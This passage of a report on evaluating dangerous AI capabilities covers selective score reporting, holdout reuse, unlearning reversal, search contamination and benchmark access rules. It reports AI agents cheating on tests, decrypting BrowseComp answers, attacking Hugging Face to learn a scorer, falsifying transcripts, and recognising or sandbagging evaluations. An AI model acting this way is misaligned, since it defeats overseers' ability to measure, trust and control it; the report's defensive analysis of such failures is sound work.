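If an alarm goes off at 60%, one version has about a 3% chance of setting it off by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 versions does so is 44%.

The effect on a rule-in test can be severe. In the earlier example, 2% of incapable models and 70% of capable ones passed the hard test, so a model that passed had an 80% chance of being capable. If every developer tries 20 versions and reports the best, about 33% of incapable models and practically all capable ones will pass. A model that passes then has only a 25% chance of being capable.

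These figures assume that luck affects each version's score independently. Versions of one model tend to fail the same items, so their scores will spread less and the real effect will be smaller. The versions also usually differ in ability, so choosing the highest score partly selects the best model. If their true scores vary by about as much as the luck does, the winner will score about 63% on average but have a true score of about 57%, so about half of its lead will come from ability.

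Testing the winning version again on new items removes the rest of the inflation in its score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the gap between the winner's score and its performance on new data the "winner's curse". Its proposed correction is to split the items repeatedly, each time using one part to choose a version and the other to score it. On a small test, splitting makes the score less precise. A single even split of 100 items leaves 50 for the final score, with a standard error of 7 points.

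### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many versions there and published the rating of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and none from academic laboratories.

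Singh and colleagues then tried this themselves, submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. One got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulated gains are less useful because it reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

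Arena, the organization that runs the site, objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It calculated that a company gains about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was just noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes its best result benefits from that noise.

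Arena's better argument is that new votes keep coming in after a model's release, so early luck matters less over time. It promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes when the company had tested more than 10 versions at once. A dangerous-capability test with 100 fixed items gets no new data of this kind, and running the chosen version again on the same items would reproduce most of the luck in its first score.

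Private testing also gave companies material to train on, because each version they tested received visitors' requests. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, putting Arena data into a model's fine-tuning raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI as judge, so the result says little about ratings on the site itself. It is still a good example of training on close copies. (Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.)

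Developers can also choose a different version of a model for each test. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. When a developer does this, readers see a set of scores that no single model achieved. A company could similarly test one version for dangerous capabilities and release another.

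### Two ways to reuse a test

Statisticians have studied how to reuse test data many times without making scores misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, began by showing how bad the problem can get. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half of the examples for training and the other half as the holdout, or test data.

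An analyst picked out the variables that seemed to correlate with the label in the training data, and kept those that showed the same correlation in the holdout. A predictor built from 500 of them scored over 63% on the holdout. Although the analyst had never trained on the holdout in the usual sense, the many small checks against it were enough to inflate the score.

Dwork and colleagues put a program between the analyst and the holdout. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the predictor's scores on the training data and the holdout. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, meaning that the predictor fits the training examples better than new ones. The program then returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops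 answering when the budget runs out. In the coin-flip experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

The number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the number of holdout items, n, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. These growth rates leave out large constants. For 20 questions, answers within 10 points of the truth, 95% confidence and an overfitting budget of one, the proof requires more than a million items. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings and 10,000 holdout items, which is still 100 times as many as in a 100-item test.

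Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solved a narrower problem for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and a leaderboard displays their best scores. Their method reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, so entrants can't build on small lucky differences. It also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. If the best so far is 50% and the margin is 5 points, versions that score 47%, 52% and 54% all get the reply "50%", while a version that scores 58% gets "60%".

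After k submissions on n items, the error in the best score is at most about a constant times (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by only 26%. On an ordinary leaderboard, an entrant can make the error grow in proportion to √k, so 100 times as many submissions would make it ten times as large. When every question has two possible answers, an entrant can do this by submitting random answer sheets, keeping those that score above half, and taking a majority vote among them on each question.

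The number of items matters much more than the number of submissions. Halving the Ladder's limit takes eight times as many items. With 100 items and 20 submissions, the formula gives a limit of 31 percentage points before multiplying by the constant, which is too large to be useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Competitors often overfit less than these attacks suggest. Blum and Hardt analyzed 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating contest and found little overfitting even with the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who act only on clear improvements behave much as if the Ladder were in place. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) limits this reassurance to tests that report a single score. When a test reports several criteria, there are many ways to be "best", and the protection can weaken. This limit matters for tests of dangerous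 capabilities because evaluators often break the results down by skill or by stage of an attack.

### Do dangerous-capability tests meet the assumptions?

The two results mostly don't apply to dangerous-capability tests, because they assume that the items are independent random draws from one large pool. Experts write the items of these tests by hand, often only a few dozen of them, and the items can depend on each other. For example, in AISI's 32-step network attack, a model that gets stuck at step 10 never attempts step 11, so the 32 steps provide much less information than 32 separate questions would.

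Both methods also need someone to keep the answers from the developer, but a developer that runs the test on its own computers can usually compute the exact score as often as it likes. Dwork and colleagues' program also needs training data from the same pool as the holdout. For a test about viruses, the author would have to write a second set of similar questions and give it to the developer, which could create an information hazard and would make close copies easier to produce.

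The simplest form of the Ladder assumes one account per competitor, but two teams within a company could each open one. The Ladder also tracks the best score so far, whereas a regulator wants the score of the model about to be released. For a danger threshold, the best score so far would at least be a cautious substitute.

Neither method protects against close copies, even if all its assumptions hold. In both, the "true" score is the score a model would get on new items from the same pool. Training on close copies can raise that true score, as it did on MuSR, and the methods would then measure the increase accurately. Even careful statistics can't show whether the model has also become more dangerous.

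One practical lesson does carry over, which is that a developer told only whether a model passed gets far less usable information than one that sees the exact score after every run.

### When the score is too low

A developer that manipulates its score on an ordinary benchmark almost always wants it higher, but on a dangerous-capability test it may want the score higher or lower. A high score on a hacking test is good advertising, but the company may also have to delay a release or pay for safeguards because of it. Outsiders who suspect that a developer has influenced a score therefore can't simply adjust it downward.

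An inflated score leads a company to take precautions it didn't need, and after several such false alarms people may stop taking the test seriously. If the score is deflated, the company may be falsely reassured and release a dangerous model without safeguards. Whether developers should have these tests at all depends partly on how likely each error is.

Anything that raises a score can also be used to lower it. A developer can train a model to refuse the test items or close copies of them. It may do this with good intentions, because the dangerous-looking questions it uses for safety training will resemble the test. It can also keep the lowest-scoring version. Suppose all 20 versions from the earlier example have a true score of 50%, and a score of 41% or more triggers the alarm. Every version should trigger it, but there is a 44% chance that at least one will score 40% or less.

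In the earlier example, a model that failed the easy test had only a 0.3% chance of being capable. If developers try 20 versions and report a failure if any of them produces one, that chance rises to about 2%, again assuming that luck affects each version independently.

A model may also do badly on purpose, without its developer's knowledge.

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, which is called unlearning. If it works, a low score is accurate. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about hazardous biology on which guessing gets about 25%. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with prompts designed to draw it out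 or by altering the model itself. The table gives the test scores for the original model and four of the methods.

| Model | Before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Before the attacks, all four methods seem to have worked almost perfectly. With representation rerouting, an evaluator who could only send prompts would have measured 28% and concluded that the knowledge was gone, while one who could retrain the model would have measured 66%. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but it also damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

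The retraining took no more than 16 steps on at most 128 examples, which came from biology papers and not the test questions. For six of the eight methods, a single step brought back more than 25 points. A model could hardly learn a field that quickly, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

Che and colleagues worked with one small model family, and other models may behave differently. Methods have also improved somewhat. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), the score of a model treated with an older method rose from 38.9% back to 61.0% within 25 steps, close to its original 64.8%. A newer method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

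How much this matters depends on what access people will have to the model. If users can only send prompts to a company's servers, knowledge that prompts can't bring out is not much use to them, and the low score is a fairly good measure of what they can get from the model. If the company publishes the model, lets customers fine-tune it, or loses it to thieves, the relevant score is the one after retraining.

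A control test can help detect deflated scores as well as inflated ones, but it has to be close to the original test. Successful unlearning lowers a model's scores on hazardous biology but not on general biology, and training a model to fail one particular test of hazardous biology has the same effect. New questions about the same hazards, in a different format, can distinguish the two. If a model fails the original test but does well on the new questions, it still has the knowledge.

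## Can a test be kept secret from the model that takes it?

Asking a model new questions about the same hazards works only if it can't look up the answers during the test. Benchmark developers mostly protect answers with rules for people, such as BioDisclose's terms for its restricted material. A model that can search the web and run code hasn't agreed to these terms and has usually never seen them. If there is a copy of the answers where the model could find it, they stay secret only if technical barriers block access or the model doesn't open the copy.

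Models sometimes look for a test's answers while taking it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined the institute's computer security tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software in case it revealed the answer. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI thinks the amount of cheating depends a good deal on how a developer trains a model.

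### Finding the answers by searching

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that searches for information during a test can find material from the test itself that gives clues to an answer. This search-time contamination can inflate a model's score even if its training data contained no test items.

Han and colleagues ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Each agent answered the GPQA questions four times. The researchers logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if one of the sources was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

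The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the leaked one and submitted the leaked one.

Agents might do better on flagged questions simply because those questions are easier. To check this, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again, and accuracy dropped by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter on this benchmark because one OpenAI model led another by 2.2 points, but half a point would not have changed that order.

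The full effect on these agents may have been larger, because the check recognized only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, so later pages had evidently been helping, and some may have discussed or copied the questions. But agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the datasets there. The 3% figure therefore describes one company's products in mid-2025, not search agents in general.

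The official versions of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were already behind an access gate on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded the questions again without one. This matters for access rules because a gate controls only the official copy, and one careless person with access can post another copy outside it.

### What marker strings can do

Many authors add a long sequence of characters, often called a canary string, to their test files. The string should appear nowhere else, so a developer can search its training data for the string and throw out any file that contains it. If a model can recite the string, that is good evidence that it trained on such a file.

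Marker strings are easy to add and prevent accidental training on a test, but they protect only the copies that carry them. Han and colleagues found copies on Hugging Face without the string, which the uploader had removed in some cases. Filtering for the marker also misses blog posts that discuss a single question, and the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. Markers work only if the developer chooses to filter for them. They offer no protection during a test, because a search tool can return a marked page like any other.

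### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

Testers can't switch off web search for some tests. BrowseComp, for example, measures whether a model can find hard-to-find answers on the web. The answers to its 1,266 questions are public but encrypted.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.6's results on this test in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. According to a summary in PKM Wiki, a collection of online notes, 11 of the 1,266 answers came from benchmark material when several agents worked together. Most of these were ordinary leaks, such as answers in papers and blog posts. But in two cases the model suspected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the password was in publicly accessible code, and the model obtained the answers to all 1,266 questions.

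The rate was 0.87% with multiple agents and 0.24% with a single agent, as ypyl (2026) relays in *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning*. A likely reason is that several agents search more than one does. One of the episodes used about 40.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 38 times the median. A tighter limit on computing time might have prevented that episode, but would also have made the test a poorer measure of the most the model can do.

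The effect on the scores was small. In its revised documentation for the model, Anthropic marked three single-agent answers as wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have given about 85.9%. Rerunning the questions measures the model's ability more fairly, but it also gives the model another try at questions it might have failed.

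Encrypting the answers was still worthwhile because it keeps readable copies out of search results and training data collected from the web, and stops people from seeing them by accident. But the password is published with the answers, so anyone who can find it and run the published code can read them, and models can now do both. An author who wants outsiders to check answers without reading them needs another method, such as hashing, which scrambles the answers in a way that no password reverses.

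Anthropic also noticed that test runs leave traces on the web. Some shopping sites turn every search query into a lasting public page, even when no product matches. A model that searches for parts of a BrowseComp question can therefore leave them for later models to find. Running a test with open internet access can slowly make it public, even if no person leaks it.

### Breaking in to learn how the scoring works

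Models went much further in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which a model has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

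Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out from published code what the flags were. But the benchmark's paper described a check on whether a model had used the intended flaw. The agents expected to fail this check, so they looked for details of the scorer that would help them fool it.

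OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators hadn't checked these labels in detail and considered the two motives hard to separate. In its technical report, OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Either motive would be a reason to go after private test material, so an evaluator has to protect the scorer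 as carefully as the answers.

The attack also made tests less secret. While trying to pass a test, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset there. On July 20 OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym.

These events suggest two rules for grading code. The correct answers shouldn't be computable from anything the author publishes, so each run needs a fresh secret. Grading should also run on a separate machine that the agents can never reach. In July, some of it ran where the agents had been working, and they learned part of the command that started the scorer.

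Keeping the scoring rules secret is a weaker protection. The agents relied on a public description that didn't match OpenAI's scorer, so they kept hacking for days after they had the flags. It would be better to design a scorer whose rules wouldn't help a model that can't do the task. The evaluator could then publish the rules in full and keep only the answers secret.

A scorer that reads the record of an agent's actions has another weakness, because the agent may be able to change that record. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, the record should come from a system outside the agent's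 control.

### When a model recognizes a test

A test may measure less if the model recognizes it, even if the model never finds the answers. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). That test measured the model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

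Recognition is a serious problem for that kind of test. Suppose a model sabotages 10% of its tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and none when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, an evaluator will see sabotage in only 4 of every 1,000 tasks, compared with 100 in 1,000 outside testing. AISI had already advised caution in interpreting its earlier alignment results, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

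The 96% figure shows only that the model considered the possibility that it was in a test, not that it believed it was. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary use. If the model also considered the possibility in 90% of its everyday work, it could barely tell tests from ordinary use, while a rate of 1% would mean that it recognizes tests very well.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it matters less whether the model recognizes the test, as long as it performs as well as it can, because recognizing that a laboratory problem comes from a test doesn't help solve it. Recognition matters if the model can then look up the answers, as Claude did with BrowseComp, or if it deliberately performs badly.

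### What the remedies give up

Cutting off network access prevents search-time contamination, but it can change what the test measures. One of Perplexity's agents scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search on as with search off, and leaks explain little of the difference. AISI gave agents internet access in some of its security tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

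Blocking a model's internet access also has to include indirect routes. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet, and OpenAI concluded that the restriction had been insufficient.

For a rule-in test, an evaluator can start offline. If the model passes without the internet, it has shown the capability, and there is little need to run the riskier online test. But a model that fails offline might still pass with search, so the evaluator also needs the online test before concluding that the model lacks the capability. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of protection for online tests, including filtering which sites the model can search and checking the retrieved pages for test questions.

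Someone also has to look for cheating afterward. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, which delays publication. Asking the model isn't a substitute, because models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, but reading that reasoning can still be useful. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

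Separate grading gives up the least realism because the task itself stays the same, but it limits the evidence available for scoring. If the grading machine receives only a flag, the evaluator still needs a trustworthy record of the run to determine whether the model exploited the intended flaw or obtained the flag some other way.

Fresh tasks leave little for a model to find, provided their authors don't build them from material already online. But they are expensive, and they make scores from different rounds harder to compare. An author in a hurry is also more likely to write a task that can't be solved, which can be dangerous. AISI once misconfigured a security test so that it was impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

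A task with no known answer has no answer key to keep secret. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems grew to 50 unsolved mathematics problems in July 2026. Epoch AI also removed three that fell short of its standards for verification or importance. Such tasks work only where people can check a solution without already having one. In computer security, the equivalent is to look for unknown flaws in real software, as Irregular had GPT-6 Astra do. This is very realistic, but if the model succeeds, the evaluator has a working attack to keep secret, which may be more dangerous than an answer key. In biology, checking a new answer could require making the dangerous thing it describes.

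Nobody knows in advance whether a task of this kind can be solved, so a model attempting one may end up in the same position as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognizing broken tasks and stopping safely. That should make testing safer, but a model that learns to stop may also give up on hard but solvable tasks, which would make its score on a dangerous-capability test too low.

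## What access rules have benchmarks used, and how have they held up?

Most tests have known answers, and whoever writes a test has to decide who else may have the answers. Access rules have ranged from a request that developers can ignore to keeping the test inside a government institute. The table lists nine arrangements, roughly from most open to most closed. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chatbots give harmful replies. The FrontierMath entries describe the version in use until June 2026.

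| Test | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who runs it | What enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's public tasks | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | A request not to train on them |
| AILuminate, practice prompts | Developers preparing for the test | No answer key; AI models judge the replies | Developers | Little, but official grades come from other prompts |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for 237 of 290 problems | Epoch AI and OpenAI | A contract and a verbal promise |
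| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for 28 of 48 problems | The same | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI holds back 20 problems |
| AILuminate, reserved prompts | MLCommons and the tested model's host | No answer key | MLCommons | MLCommons keeps the files; the host could keep a record |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | ARC Prize and the tested model's host | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize keeps the files; the host could keep a record |
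| METR's fuller suite | METR and people it chooses | The same | Mostly METR | METR keeps the files |
| UK AI Security Institute's own tests | The institute and its contractors | The same | The institute | A government body keeps the files |
| ARC-AGI, private set | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize, on competition entries | The entries run offline |

### Requests and reserved prompts

METR informally asks developers not to train on its public tasks. The request probably helps prevent accidental training, because a developer that wants honest scores has its own reasons to filter the tasks out of its training data. But METR can't inspect that data, so it can't tell whether a developer ignored the request. The HCAST contributor's comparison of public and private tasks couldn't settle that either. METR's main protection is therefore the tasks it hasn't published.

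AILuminate, which MLCommons released in December 2024, has 24,000 prompts. Half form an open practice set that developers can use to find their models' weak points, and the other half are kept closed for official grading.

With 12,000 prompts in each half, even a small difference between a model's two scores is detectable. If 5% of a model's replies are harmful and the prompts are reasonably independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about half a percentage point between the halves. Tests that depend on scarce experts have too few questions to be nearly as precise.

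The reserved prompts can't reveal whether a model was trained on close copies of them, but this matters less for AILuminate. If a model trained to refuse the practice prompts also refuses the reserved ones, it has become safer, at least against requests of that kind. The same training before a dangerous-capability test would hide an ability without removing it. A practice set therefore suits tests of behavior better than tests of what a model can do.

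### When the questions pass through the developer's servers

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two unpublished sets of 120 tasks each in ARC-AGI-2, one semi-private and one private. ARC Prize has tested commercial models on the semi-private tasks over the internet, so the companies that host those models have received the tasks, and ARC Prize accepts that some may leak. It uses the private tasks for the final scoring of its competition, and no outsider should have received them.

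ARC Prize tests the strongest models only on its less protected tasks. In December 2024, its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private and 400 public tasks. ARC Prize didn't use the fully private set because, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Position*, the company that operates a model can record the questions sent to it and might later train on them. To use the private tasks safely, ARC Prize would have needed to run a copy of o3 on its own machines, and developers rarely hand over their most valuable models.

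ARC Prize withholds the answers, but this protects its benchmark less than it would most others because people find the puzzles easy. An employee with the questions could work out the answers in an afternoon. Withholding only the answers is more useful when the questions are hard for everyone.

Most secret tests could fairly be called "semi-private". When METR, MLCommons or AISI tests a model on its developer's servers, those servers process everything the model reads. The evaluator can ask the developer not to keep records, but has to trust it to comply. Epoch AI avoided this problem for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it ran the model through another company, Fireworks, for data security. This was possible because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

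AISI runs the tests on its cyber ranges itself and publishes general descriptions of the ranges and the results. A developer's records of a run would show only the parts of the network the agents reached, which reveals less than a complete set of questions would. A promise not to train on the material wouldn't be enough, because some of it may be sensitive for national security, as Bucknall and colleagues point out.

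The semi-private approach had its hardest test in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March with 135 game-like environments, again split into public, semi-private and private sets. *Gap between human frontier models*, by ddxgz, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the same set with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier private reasoning.

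Either a leak or a much better model could produce such a jump. The 37-point difference between the two setups is weak evidence against a leak, because a model that had memorized solutions should have depended less on its notes. ARC Prize also observed the model working out the rules of unfamiliar environments and writing them down in its own shorthand, which looks more like solving the games than remembering them.

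ARC Prize also restricts how developers prepare for its benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC's creator, François Chollet, who rules out software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings if every customer can use them and the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3. This limits how far a developer can tailor a system to the test while leaving room for good elicitation. The rule would be too strict for a dangerous-capability test, since an attacker is free to tailor software to the task.

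High scores also make a semi-private test less secret. If a developer keeps the records of a run, those records contain almost no correct solutions when the model scores 0.43%, but a correct solution to nearly every environment when it scores 99.9%, even if ARC Prize never released one. An evaluator testing that developer's next model should assume that the old questions are no longer secret.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

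FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark, and no threshold for catastrophic risk depends on it. It is relevant here because its owners have disclosed an unusual amount about who held the problems, and because the dispute over it is the best-known case of a developer having access to a supposedly secret test.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished maths problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write. The problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a program can check them and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

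On December 20, OpenAI announced o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that competing models all scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" scored over 25%. That day's revision of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which Epoch had not mentioned publicly before, but still didn't explain what OpenAI could see.

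In January 2025, after a contractor complained online that the mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's role, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 problems for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run most of the test whenever it liked, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch to run it.

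OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, calling it a "verbal agreement". A written promise would have strengthened Epoch's legal position if evidence of a breach had emerged, but it would not have helped Epoch find that evidence, which requires access to OpenAI's training data.

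Many contributors hadn't known who was paying. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch requested permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch admitted that it had not done this systematically.

### What the critics could show

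Epoch defended the arrangement mainly on practical grounds. Good problems at this level are expensive, and Epoch had approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, which also offered technical expertise. An AI company has its own reasons to keep such a test clean, since the test is no longer a useful measurement once the company's model has memorized the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the o3 score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

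The critics had two separate complaints. One was about honesty toward contributors and the public. Some mathematicians might have declined the work if they had known that OpenAI would get the problems, though at least one contributor had guessed who the sponsor was and took part anyway. Epoch conceded this complaint, and the documents support it.

The other complaint was that access might have inflated o3's score. Meyer reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked OpenAI to disclose how far it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Others worried that OpenAI could use the test to guide its research even if it never trained on a problem. These questions were reasonable, but nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath. Critics could not easily have found any, because they lacked OpenAI's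 training data and, at the time, a completed held-out set to compare scores on.

### When the held-out set was ready

In his January apology, Besiroglu described the held-out set as if it already existed, but in a fuller explanation, Epoch AI said it was still finalizing the 50 problems. The conflict-of-interest statement that Besiroglu and colleagues added to their launch announcement leaves the date unclear because it has a placeholder for the version's month and day.

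The held-out problems were probably ready at the end of February 2025. Epoch's first version with all 300 problems is dated February 28, and the reference site systems-analysis.ru gives the same date for the collection's completion. If that version included the held-out problems, as it appears to have done, they were ready ten weeks after OpenAI announced o3's score. At the time of the announcement, no one could have compared o3's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

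Epoch published its own test of o3 in April 2025, after OpenAI released the model, and o3 scored about 10%. Crouse reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that it scored below two smaller OpenAI models. The gap was similar for o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI had reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%.

Epoch AI suggests the differences may have arisen because OpenAI used better software around the model, used more computing time, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 Epoch used. The choice of problems probably can't explain the o3 gap by itself. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set.

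Computing time could explain much of the rest. BusinessGhana reports that the version behind the December score probably had more computing power than the one OpenAI released. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives some idea of the possible effect. GPT-5, a later model, solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. With 32 attempts per problem it would score at most 46%, because it would still have to pick the right answer from among them.

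The low score in April is also evidence that the released model hadn't memorized the solutions. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems that Epoch used (82%), so a model that had memorized them would have scored far above 10%. This doesn't rule out memorization in the December version, which Epoch never tested and which may have differed from the released one.

### Comparing held-out problems with the rest

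Epoch added Tier 4 in mid-2025, with 50 problems harder than those in Tiers 1–3, and published two of them. Of the other 48, OpenAI has exclusive access to 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch keeps the remaining 20 to itself. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has every problem statement and all but 53 of the solutions, though the original plan was to withhold 50.

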